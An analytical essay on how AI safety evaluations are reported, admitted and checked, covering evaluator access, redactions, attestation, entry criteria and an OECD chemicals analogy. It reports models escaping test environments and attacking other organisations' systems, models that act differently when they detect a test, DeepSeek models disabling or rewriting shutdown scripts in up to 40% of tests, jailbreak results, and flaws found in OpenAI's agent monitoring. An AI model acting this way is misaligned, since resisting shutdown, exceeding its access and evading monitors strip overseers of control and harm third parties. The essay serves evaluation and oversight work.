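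Using some questions for tuning leaves fewer for the final test. An evaluator with 200 questions would have about 50 left. One harmful answer in 50 is also 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 10%, more than twice as wide as with all 200. The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of questions matters more. An evaluator with a small set would do better to write new questions for tuning than to use up the existing ones.

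Under the guidance, evaluators should also record settings that people often forget. A model's answers can vary even with its randomness setting at zero, partly because of how the supplier handles many requests at once. If a model gets several tries at a question, evaluators should report whether they counted any success as a pass, required a majority, or averaged the results. They should also look for signs that the model has detected that it is being tested, since it may then behave differently than it would with a real user.

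The guidance, however, covers only automated tests, mainly of ability. It leaves out tests of safeguards, of how likely a model is to misbehave, and of how much a model helps people. It also leaves most of the problems specific to agents to other documents. METR's time horizons, ARC-AGI-3 and the invented biology test fall largely outside its scope. The network plans to address agents next, where guidance on comparisons is most needed.

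### Gates for the tests themselves

A regime can avoid many of these problems by running every model through the same code. *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard*, by Black, Arbeid and colleagues, sets out the British institute's rules for outsiders who want to add a test to its collection for autonomous systems. The institute uses these rules to decide which tests to accept, and then decides which models to run them on.

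To add a test to the collection, a submitter must write it in Inspect, the institute's free evaluation software, and follow a fixed folder structure. The test must pass a series of automated checks, and its scoring must be fully automatic. For each distinct category of task, the submitter must include a log showing that a person or a leading model has completed at least one example. They must also run the test on a leading model and check the logs for faults in the tools. A reviewer from the institute then examines the code before the test goes into the collection.

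The most valuable requirement is probably proof that someone can complete the task. A model scores zero whether a task is broken or too hard for it, and a developer would be glad to report either zero as a sign of safety.

Black and colleagues recommend some things without requiring them. They would like a task to stay difficult for one or two years, and they discourage asking a model to grade answers with a number, because such grades are known to be biased and inaccurate. They also recommend a standard agent, but tell submitters to build their own if doing so would materially improve performance, so even this strict standard allows some freedom in elicitation.

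Automatic scoring lets the institute run a test on many models without hiring people to grade the answers, but requiring it excludes some of the best evidence about misuse. Uplift studies can't qualify because they need human volunteers, and neither can a week of probing by an expert. The requirement is reasonable for one collection in an institute that also does other kinds of testing. If a regime accepted only evaluations that met it, they would provide very little evidence about anything other than tasks a computer can score.

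Edison's biology table has a simpler rule. A model appears only if it has results for at least 14 of the 15 parts, because comparisons with more incomplete runs "would be misleading". Even one missing part can matter. The leading model averages 0.609 over 14 parts, and a zero on the missing part would lower its average to 0.568, a bigger drop than the gap between first and second place.

*Every Eval Ever* (2026) takes the opposite approach and puts results from many sources into a common format, including the settings that determine whether two scores are comparable. It excludes much less, but leaves readers to decide which results can be compared. A regime could combine the two approaches by storing everything in the common format and ranking only the results whose settings match.

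### Whether uniform settings are fair

Developers can object that uniform settings aren't neutral, because a prompt or harness that suits one company's model may handicap another's. The table then partly measures how well each model fits the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* supports this objection. It compared changes of harness with plain reruns on seven models and found that the harness mattered for some of them, but no harness was consistently best. A regime therefore can't solve the problem by finding the best harness and giving it to everyone.

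Testing every model with the same settings can put some at an unfair disadvantage, and in a safety test this is also dangerous. If the settings fail to bring out what a model can do, the regime will accept a falsely reassuring result. ISED adds that overly rigid rules encourage gaming. A developer that knew the exact prompts could train its model to refuse those and little else.

Developers that choose their own test settings will choose ones that produce the score they want, which may be high or low depending on the test. OpenAI had good reason to help Astra get 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, because a high score there is good publicity. On a test of biological weapons, a developer wants a low score and has no commercial reason to point out that another harness would raise it. Uniform settings are therefore most likely to mislead on tests like this, where the developer won't object to a score that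 is too low.

The ARC Prize Foundation has a good practice of publishing two scores, one from common settings and one for the best result anybody could get out of the model. A regime would use the common score to rank models and the higher one to decide whether a model is dangerous. For dangerous abilities, an outside evaluator or a public institute has to put in the extra effort to get the higher score, because the developer has an incentive to score low.

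Best-effort scores would still depend on how much effort went into them. Regimes could limit this by giving every model the same budget of staff time, computing and attempts, and letting the evaluator use it differently on each one. An equal budget doesn't guarantee an equally good result, because some models are harder to work with, but it is much fairer than testing one model for a month and another for an afternoon. Adding this second score roughly doubles the cost of testing, so a regime short of money could reserve it for models whose first score is near a danger threshold.

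### The invented submission

The two-page summary could satisfy parts of STREAM quite easily. It already gives the number of questions and the state of the safeguards, and the evaluator could add the exact model version, the interval and how it graded the answers. A full account would also need a sample question with the dangerous parts removed and some point of comparison for the 2%. STREAM and the network's guidance deal mainly with tests of ability, so they only loosely fit this test of a protected model.

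The 2% is comparable to another model's result only if that model answers the same 200 questions, once each, with its normal safeguards on and the same people grading. Suppose a second model gives ten harmful answers under these conditions. It looks worse, at 5% to 2%, but the strength of the evidence depends on which questions produced the harmful answers.

If the ten questions the second model failed include all four that the first model failed, then the second model failed six questions that the first passed, and the first failed none that the second passed. Two equally safe models would differ by at least this much only about 3% of the time. If the ten and the four are entirely different questions, the second model failed ten that the first passed, and the first failed four that the second passed. Equally safe models would differ by at least that much about 18% of the time. The totals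 are the same in both cases, so evaluators can't tell the cases apart from totals alone. The regime should ask each evaluator for a list of question numbers and outcomes, which fits on a single page and reveals nothing about the questions.

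## How far outsiders can check the evidence

With a list of question numbers and outcomes, a regime could compare two models, but it couldn't tell whether the evaluator graded the answers correctly or whether the developer supplied the model it claimed to. Somebody has to check those things against the underlying records, which are mostly inside the companies. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Thorsten Holz describes how OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed in 2026 that their research models had got out of test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting it, but argues that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

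A reader who has only the published report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it gives. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two. A reader can use these questions to spot an inflated conclusion, but only an evaluator with access to the developer's internal evidence can catch a false number, by comparing it with logs, code and training data. Neither check does much to catch an evaluator's own carelessness or bias. For that, a second evaluator has to repeat the work, by rerunning the test or going through the same records.

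### Redactions, non-disclosure terms and attestation

The original evaluator has already seen any redacted passage, but readers of the published report cannot follow the argument at that point. A second evaluator who starts from the published report may not know what to repeat.

Redactions do much less damage if the evaluator can say what is missing. When a reader asked about METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato said the cuts were details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report, and that none of them affected METR's conclusions. Later reports do this with a "redaction summary statement". METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, opens with one. It states that OpenAI redacted nothing important to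 the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* objected that OpenAI had "broad editorial control" and could refuse future access if it disliked the findings. The worry about future access is fair, but the claim about editorial control goes too far. Being able to cut passages didn't let OpenAI write the conclusions, and METR told readers about the cuts that mattered.

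A report can have a clean redaction statement even if some material was removed. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the public version lost several "interesting pieces of color" that supported key claims, but METR didn't consider these losses serious enough to qualify its statement. METR also set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, partly because its work depends on good relationships with the companies. Readers therefore rely on METR's judgement of what is important.

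Readers are worse off still if the contract forbids the evaluator to disclose redactions. If evaluators always flag important cuts, readers can infer from an unflagged report that nothing important was cut. They can't infer this when the evaluator isn't allowed to flag cuts, so even a report that the developer left untouched becomes harder to trust.

Evaluators usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement to see a developer's internal evidence. The agreement lets them check that evidence but limits what readers can check, and it binds them long after the report comes out. The greatest harm is probably that evaluations become harder to repeat. The first evaluator can't share its notes or logs, so the second has to negotiate its own agreement with the developer, which can refuse or offer less access. An agreement may also stop an evaluator from correcting a developer that later describes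 the findings too favourably. A regime could require an exception for such corrections.

An attestation is a developer's formal confirmation that information it gave the evaluator is true. METR used something similar in its GPT-5 evaluation, an "assurance checklist" that OpenAI answered. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its results weren't misleading. Attestation helps when the evaluator can't inspect something directly, or when an employee may have misremembered it. The company has to find out the truth before it signs, and a false signed statement could harm it more than a careless remark.

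If an evaluator has not verified a fact that the developer attested to, readers have only the developer's word for it. A second evaluator who obtains the same attestation learns nothing new. Reports should therefore mark which facts the evaluator verified and which the developer only attested to.

### Why access is not evidence

In September 2026, after the leading companies had promised to give evaluators access, the American think tank Brookings published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence*, an article on how to ensure that this access produces useful results. An evaluator with access could spend a month at a developer and learn nothing that bears on a safety claim.

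Suppose an evaluator reads 300 logs of a company's internal use of its agents and finds no misbehaviour. If the evaluator drew the logs at random and would have recognised misbehaviour, it can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all logs contain any. If the company picked the logs, the evaluator has learned only about those 300, because they may not be typical of the rest.

Even with access to more of the company's records, the evaluator needs a method that works. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a report on a Brookings workshop in April, found that many existing evaluation practices are ill-suited to agents that act on their own over long periods.

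Access still matters. Apollo Research (2026) argues that external evaluators need deeper access, including to models' internals, because a model may behave better when it detects a test. Apollo does external evaluations and benefits from such access, but the argument is sound. For instance, evaluators can use logs of real internal use to see what a model did when it had less reason to suspect a test, and they can get those logs only from the company.

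The Access Levels grade only the evaluator's access. A standard that did the same would record only what the evaluator had the chance to find. A common standard should also record which claim the evaluator set out to test, who chose the sample, and what finding would have counted against the claim. This information fits in a paragraph and rarely includes trade secrets.

### The METR and Redwood pilot

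METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026 to test the system the company uses to monitor its own agents. According to a Reuters report carried by CNA, the two researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI employees accompanied them on site.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October, from which OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose any redactions, though they said they expected future evaluations to be more transparent. UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, which relays a report by CNBC, says the evaluators never meant the pilot to provide full public transparency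 about the system.

Two competent outsiders found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system. OpenAI told them that it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. They had tested the system as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was already expanding it. A reader in October therefore had to rely on OpenAI alone to know whether it had dealt with the flaws in that older version.

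Something similar happened with GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of the model's safeguards. The article concludes that only OpenAI's word supports the claim that the model is safe to release. That is right about the final safeguards but a little strong overall, since SecureBio had tested what the model could do in biology.

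A retest should usually take much less time than the original search, because the evaluators know where to look. A regime could list a flaw as open until an outsider confirms the repair. It could then accept the pilot as evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had weaknesses, but not that the monitoring now works.

A year earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) listed broader aims for outside assessment: validating safety claims, guarding against blind spots and increasing transparency. The pilot clearly helped with blind spots, but it did little for transparency and did not validate any claims about the repaired system.

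### The four agreements of November 2026

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for what it called the first phase of embedded evaluations. The table draws on the announcements thezvi quotes. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) is the source for the general rule that assessors may publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information.

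| Assessor | Scope | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would detect it; six people for four months | Selected models, including unreleased ones; saved versions from training; relevant data, test results and monitoring systems; approved staff | Two reports, subject to redaction |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from rewards | Samples of saved versions, records of what the model did in training and tests, and monitoring records for that run | Findings, under the general rule |
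| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests; six weeks | Selected models, including unreleased ones; the tests and results; safety case documents; researchers | Findings, but none about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings, to help monitor and debug training | Models during training runs | Findings as the work progresses, though mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

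Apollo's agreement is the most useful to an outside reader because it states four claims in advance, each of which could turn out to be false: training did not give models an incentive for subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Apollo will also list the questions it couldn't assess.

UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, citing TechCrunch, reports that Apollo can examine only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not because it is unfavourable. Apollo can sometimes tell a real security concern from an excuse, but an outsider can't. It would help if Apollo's reports included the number of refusals and the reason for each.

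METR can set its own priorities within the training run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a wider survey of misalignment. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

Transluce's restriction is serious for readers because they depend on an evaluator for information about models that stay inside the company, whereas they can eventually try released models themselves. OpenAI and Transluce plan about eight weeks of broader follow-up work in early 2027, including on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

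thezvi compares Goodfire's role to contract work, and OpenAI's own description of the main audience supports him, so a regime should treat it as technical help and not as an external check.

#### How the attestation rule works

Apollo's terms restrict what it can publish from conversations with OpenAI staff. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that somebody switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can publish this if it can establish the fact independently, for instance from the monitoring records. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI for a formal attestation, and can publish the fact only if OpenAI agrees. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

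The right to report a refusal is valuable because without it, OpenAI could suppress anything that had no written record, and readers would never know. Reporting a refusal at least creates some downside for the company. The rule also protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, since one engineer may know only part of the story.

The rule is harder on the engineer, because OpenAI can infer from a request for attestation that somebody has talked about the monitor, and only a limited number of people could have. OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the assessors, OpenAI has to be involved before the conversation becomes substantive. An employee with a serious complaint would have good reason to keep quiet, particularly after the October dismissals. An evaluator could reduce the risk of exposing a source by asking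 for attestations in batches that mix sensitive facts with routine ones.

### Whether OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their pledges

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access", matching a pledge by Anthropic. Several critics say the November terms fall well short of this. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. According to thezvi, the engagements are also short, and none includes a check of whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

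The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed agree. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. Mikita Balesni said that auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access during his last week at the company, after Altman had publicly promised much more.

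OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. OpenAI's Lama Ahmad said the access was deep and covered the tools and models most important for assessing safety claims. In the announcement quoted by ITPro, OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House accord and mentioned further embedded work in the longer term.

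The former employees have a quarrel with OpenAI, but their argument rests on the assessors' published terms, which include approved lists of staff, fixed periods and narrow scopes. Ordinary employees don't see everything either, and a new recruit might never work on the largest training run. But a recruit can ask a colleague in another team what went wrong last month without first notifying the company. On any ordinary reading, the November terms don't provide employee-like access. They may satisfy the accord, which asks for much less, and they could still develop into what Altman promised.

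Anthropic has done more about access. In October it gave METR access similar to an employee's. On 20 October and 5 November, METR published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. In the spring, before the September pledge, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring.

Anthropic has disclosed less to readers. For example, it redacted parts of METR's assessment of Anthropic's research pace. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, the law professor Evelyn Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. METR's published criticisms are a good sign, but the answer depends partly on whether anyone else can examine the same records.

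### Developers' reasons for secrecy

Developers have real reasons to limit what outsiders see. CNA reports that they fear evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. People do move between evaluators and companies, and someone who has studied a training method will remember it when they change jobs. Barring evaluators from working for a competitor for some months after an evaluation would help more than hiding the evidence from them.

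Attackers also target evaluators. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but a developer could reasonably prefer evaluators to work on its premises, as they did in the pilot.

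Publishing every detail of a weakness in a monitoring system could help someone exploit it, at least until the company has repaired it. That risk justifies cutting technical detail and delaying publication, but not keeping the detail from a second evaluator who works under the same security rules.

Legal risk is another likely reason, though companies have less cause to mention it. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, and that the state's attorney general cited 80 incidents that he says showed a loss of control. A company being sued has good reason to sign few attestations and keep its internal messages private, because its opponents might use them in court. A regime needn't defer to this concern, since the facts that would embarrass a company in court may matter most to public safety.

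None of these reasons supports a ban on saying that a redaction exists. METR has disclosed redactions in other reports, so disclosure is workable.

A second evaluator could ease much of the remaining conflict between secrecy and checking by reading the confidential report and publishing only a verdict. After the pilot, for example, someone from a third organisation could have spent a day reading the 61 pages at OpenAI's office and then said publicly whether the summary was fair. METR and Redwood could also have published a cryptographic hash of the report, which is a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters a word. If a court or regulator later released the full text, readers could use the hash to confirm that it was the original.

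### The invented submission

Readers can verify very little from the two-page summary of the biological weapons test. They can confirm that 4 out of 200 is 2%, and they can use Stanford HAI's questions to see that a test with the safeguards on doesn't show what the model could do without them. They can't check whether the evaluator asked 200 questions, whether it graded the answers correctly, or whether the developer had an awkward paragraph removed.

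With only query access, the evaluator couldn't confirm that the model was near-final or that the safeguards were the ones the developer planned to launch, so it too had to take some of this on trust. The summary presents both points as facts, but they are unsigned statements by the developer. A regime should ask the developer to attest to them formally and ask the evaluator for a redaction statement. Neither would take more than a few lines.

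A second evaluator could repeat the test if the first one confidentially shared its questions and the model's saved answers. Suppose the second evaluator put the same 200 questions to the released model and got no harmful answers, where the first had counted four. The developer might have repaired the safeguards, the first evaluator might have graded four harmless answers as harmful, or the model might have answered differently by chance. Regrading the saved answers would show whether the first evaluator made a mistake. To distinguish a repair from chance, the second evaluator would need to question the old version again, so the developer should have to keep that version until the check is finished.

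## What is gained and lost when entry criteria are loosened

Where no law compels developers to take part, those that find the entry criteria too burdensome can submit nothing, and the regime then can't demand saved model versions, attestations or redaction statements from them. Supporters of looser criteria conclude that weak evidence from many developers is worth more than strong evidence from a few. Opponents predict that careful developers will notice that less effort is now enough, and cut back. Looser criteria could easily both bring in more developers and weaken the evidence from careful ones, so the dispute is about the size of each effect.

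*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 model reports to the organisations behind them, and finds that 68% were the developers' own work. Few outside evaluators are visible, the same ones appear in several developers' reports, and some receive money from the developers they help to evaluate. A standard that accepted only independent tests would exclude at least two-thirds of this evidence.

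### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. Ten developers are each about to release a model that has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Under firm criteria, four developers submit their models, and the tests catch 80% of the dangerous ones submitted. Under loose criteria, nine submit, but the tests catch only 40%. With two tiers, the first four take the better test and five others take the weaker one. In the last row, two of the original four switch to the weaker test because it is cheaper.

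| Entry criteria | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models passed | Dangerous models never tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Loose | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Two tiers | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.10 |
| Two tiers, two developers slip | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.10 |

Loose criteria catch slightly more of the dangerous models than firm criteria do, but they also pass almost seven times as many of them. Using two tiers catches the most, even after the slippage, but also passes far more dangerous models than firm criteria do.

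Only the extra harm from a wrong pass counts against a regime, because a dangerous model can hurt people even if nobody tests it. A wrong pass might add harm because a hospital trusts the model with riskier work or a regulator looks elsewhere. Let *h* be the extra harm from one wrong pass, as a fraction of the harm prevented by catching one dangerous model. The value of a regime is then the number of dangerous models caught minus *h* times the number wrongly passed.

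Two tiers beat firm criteria when 0.52 − 0.38*h* is greater than 0.32 − 0.08*h*, or when *h* is below about 0.67. If two developers slip, that threshold drops to about 0.32. Loose criteria without tiers beat firm ones only when *h* is below about 0.09, so they make sense only if false assurance does almost no harm.

The same arithmetic shows how many newcomers are needed to offset each careful developer that slips. Each newcomer on the weaker test adds 0.04 to the dangerous models caught and 0.06 to those passed. Each careful developer that slips moves 0.04 from caught to passed. Offsetting one such developer takes one newcomer if false assurance is harmless (*h* = 0), two at *h* = 0.25, and six at *h* = 0.5. Two people who agree on how developers would behave could therefore still disagree about whether to loosen the criteria, because they assume different values of *h*.

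A regime has some control over *h*. About 2% of the models that pass the better test are dangerous, compared with about 6% of those that pass the weaker one and 10% of untested models. Passing the weaker test is therefore some evidence of safety, but not much. Buyers can allow for this if they know which test a model passed, but if they see only the word "passed", they may underestimate the risk nearly threefold. The tiers therefore have to be visible, as they are in the assurance levels.

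The example leaves out false alarms. It also assumes that developers who stay away from a firm regime are no riskier than those who join, though they may well be riskier. If the five newcomers' models were each twice as likely to be dangerous, the lower tier would catch twice as many dangerous models and wrongly pass twice as many. More would be at stake, but without slippage the break-even point would still be 0.67.

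There is little direct evidence on how many careful developers would let their standards slip if entry criteria were loosened. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports from developers and 248 outside sources, in an area where developers mostly choose what to report. The developers' coverage of subjects such as bias, privacy and labour was sparse and often superficial, and in some areas, including environmental impact, it was declining. This suggests that voluntary reporting doesn't improve by itself. But the study is weak evidence about loosening criteria, because nobody had loosened a rule and a developer may care less about reporting its electricity use than about reporting tests for biological weapons.

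### Whether anyone acts on the findings

The calculation also assumes that catching a dangerous model prevents harm, which is true only if the developer, or somebody with power over it, acts on the finding. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three colleagues published in November 2026, looked for public evidence of such action.

They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 distinct findings. Of these, 211 were adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might indicate a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks. They then looked for a company response to each of the 179 findings that met their criteria for significant risk. A response counted only if it was a specific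 and proportionate measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to have documented the measure publicly and linked it explicitly to the finding.

Casper and colleagues found no such response to 154 of the 179 findings (86%). They found some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

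The 86% would include any findings that companies acted on without saying so, such as when a developer quietly repairs a fault or improves the next model without crediting the evaluator. Companies have reasons to do this, since announcing a repair also reveals the fault. But the study would also count a documented measure as a response even if it didn't work. The true response rate is probably higher than 14%, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

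Still, a low response rate would change the case for looser entry considerably. Suppose developers acted on only 14% of the dangerous models caught in the example. Moving from firm criteria to two tiers would then stop 0.03 more dangerous models instead of 0.20, while the number wrongly passed would rise by 0.30 as before. Two tiers would be better only if *h* were below about 0.09. (This ignores the people who read an adverse finding and avoid the model, so it is a pessimistic figure.)

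Getting developers to respond may therefore do more good than getting additional developers to submit. If the four developers under firm criteria acted on half of the findings, they would stop 0.16 dangerous models, more than twice as many as two tiers would if developers acted on 14%. The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommends formal mechanisms for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up. A regime could start by giving developers a deadline to reply publicly to each serious finding. But a duty to reply is itself an entry condition, and it would probably put off some of the developers that looser criteria are supposed to attract.

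### When a developer submits nothing

The Chinese company DeepSeek is a good test of both sides' predictions. In December 2025 it released a model called V3.2 with open weights, so anyone could download and modify it. The accompanying paper, DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), describes in detail how the company made the model cheaper to run and trained it to use tools, and claims performance comparable to GPT-5. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no mention of pre-release safety tests in the documentation. DeepSeek might have run tests and kept them private, but "we have no way to know". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the company had already made safety promises similar to those of Western developers, so promising alone had not led it to disclose any tests.

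Transformer thought V3.2 probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous, but it worried about later models, because users can easily strip the safeguards from open weights and nobody can recall the copies. It also said that one developer's apparent neglect gives others an argument for cutting corners. If that is right, leaving a large developer out of a regime could also lead others to lower their standards.

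A table that lists only accepted results would leave out V3.2, and readers might not notice. In the example, under firm criteria, such a table would omit the developers of 60% of the dangerous models. Scoring the missing developers zero would also be wrong, because it would present a lack of information as a bad result. A regime could instead give every sufficiently capable model a row, ask its developer directly whether it ran tests, and publish the findings.

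| What the regime knows | What the row should show |
|---|---|
| The developer submitted a test that meets the criteria | The result and its level |
| The developer submitted a test that falls short | The result and the condition it failed |
| The developer says it ran tests but won't share them | "Results withheld" |
| The developer did not reply | "No reply", with the date of the request |
| An outsider tested the model without the developer's help | The result, marked as unsolicited |

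The invented biological weapons test would go in the second row, where readers could see its four harmful answers. If the standard rejected the test instead, they would see the same blank as for a company that had tested nothing.

A developer with reassuring results usually has a reason to publish them, so "no reply" suggests that the developer ran no tests or disliked the results. This evidence is weak, because a company may also stay silent to save staff time or avoid legal trouble. Without other evidence, a reader should assume the ordinary risk for a model of that kind, which is 10% in the example.

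*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that these regimes put the burden of proof in the wrong place, because a developer may carry on until a third party shows that a particular system is dangerous. This is a fair description of a voluntary regime, however strict its entry criteria, because a "no reply" in a table doesn't stop a release. A law could reverse the burden for the most capable models by requiring evidence of safety before approval. The EU Code goes a small part of the way, since a developer that couldn't find an evaluator is supposed to allow for the extra uncertainty.

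#### What DeepSeek has published since

DeepSeek's documentation of safety tests hadn't improved much when it released V4 in April 2026. The model card (DeepSeek, 2026) covers the architecture, licence, intended uses and training data, but has no section on safety tests.

Outsiders filled some of the gap without being asked. In the United States, CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to rule out errors in the set-up, then ran V4 on benchmarks that the company had reported and others that it had not. In October the Beijing group Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of a smaller model, V4.1 Flash, through the interface that any customer would use. It received no money or special access from DeepSeek, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. After a warning of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. That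 fell to 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

A different kind of publication followed in late November. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek commissioned, evaluates the August version of V4 Pro. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia, a Beijing consultancy, designed, ran and interpreted the tests. The two sides agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings.

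Concordia found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the strongest models in all five areas, and that it was much safer than the April version. But it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without additional guardrails, and in 12% with them. When the evaluators used jailbreaks that adapted to the model's defences, its safety scores dropped by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Concordia also saw frequent signs that the model detected that it was being tested, and advised caution about the shutdown results in particular.

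The two sides disagree about submissions like this one. It seems to satisfy AEF-1's main conditions on control and autonomy, but the evaluators could only query the model through DeepSeek's interface, and the report came out about three months after the version it covers. Entry criteria that required access to company records would have left DeepSeek's row empty and excluded the 40% figure.

Within a year, then, a developer that had disclosed no safety tests was paying for an outside one. This supports the hope that such developers can start to take part, but it doesn't show that loose criteria bring them in, because no common regime had relaxed its criteria for DeepSeek in the meantime. Its competitors' actions are a likelier influence. Metro Libre's *DeepSeek encarga a una consultora externa una evaluación* reports that Z.ai had worked with Concordia in September, and *DeepSeek tests whether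 V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) adds that Tencent had outside firms test its Hy4 model before release. DeepSeek didn't respond to a request for comment, so its reasons are unknown.

Another way to attract reluctant developers is to hide their names. In July 2025 CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, reported on 15 models, including two from DeepSeek. It rated two models as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT anonymised most of its results. A regulator can still learn from such a table how common a problem is, but a customer can't tell which two high-risk models to avoid, and the developer of the best model gets no credit. Anonymity makes sense for a trial round, but it removes most of the pressure on developers to improve.

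### How chemical regulators admit newcomers

Chemical regulators let newcomers into their system without lowering the standard for evidence. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, runs an agreement called Mutual Acceptance of Data. If a company tests a pesticide in one participating country, the others have to accept the data, so the company needn't repeat the test. OECD's *Testing of chemicals* puts the savings at about €309 million a year and notes that fewer animals die in tests.

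The OECD sets three conditions for a study:

1. The laboratory followed the OECD's published test methods and its Principles of Good Laboratory Practice, which cover things like calibrating equipment, preventing contamination, and recording and archiving results.
2. The national inspection programme has inspected the laboratory.
3. The OECD has evaluated that inspection programme, and the programme passed.

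If a study meets all three, every participating country must accept it. *Being signed up to the OECD Mutual Acceptance of Data agreement* (2019), a blog post by the MHRA, the British medicines regulator, explains that these duties rest on OECD council decisions that legally bind members. The duty covers only the data, so a government can still decide for itself whether the chemical is safe enough to sell.

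Countries outside the OECD can join in stages. A *provisional* member has to accept other members' data immediately, but they don't have to accept its data yet. Meanwhile it builds its own inspection programme, attends the working group's meetings and training, and observes inspections elsewhere. Three experts then visit to evaluate the programme. If the working group approves, the OECD's council can invite the country to become a full member, and the other members must then accept its data. Seven countries have completed this process: Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

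OECD countries aren't exempt from the third condition. According to its OECD country list, nobody has to accept data from a country whose programme hasn't passed. The duty to accept data is also limited to the types of product a programme covers, so OECD rules don't require anyone to accept cosmetics studies from a country whose inspectors don't deal with cosmetics.

Provisional entry solves the slippage problem in the numerical example. Developers slip to a lower tier when it gets them most of what the higher tier would. A full member of the chemicals agreement would gain nothing by going back to provisional status, because other countries could then refuse its data. An AI regime could likewise publish a newcomer's results with a "provisional" label but not count them towards a legal duty or a government contract. The newcomer would get experience and some public credit, and careful developers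 would have no reason to drop to provisional status. But this only works if full acceptance is worth having. Chemical companies want to sell in dozens of countries that require the tests, whereas most AI developers can release a model without passing anyone's tests.

The agreement is also less strict about independence than most proposals for AI. According to the OECD guidance, any laboratory can qualify, including a private company's own. Regulators rely on detailed methods, complete records and regular inspections to keep these laboratories honest. An AI regime could try this with developers' internal tests, which already make up most of the evidence. Inspectors would visit the testing team, check that it keeps logs and model versions, and rerun a sample of its tests.

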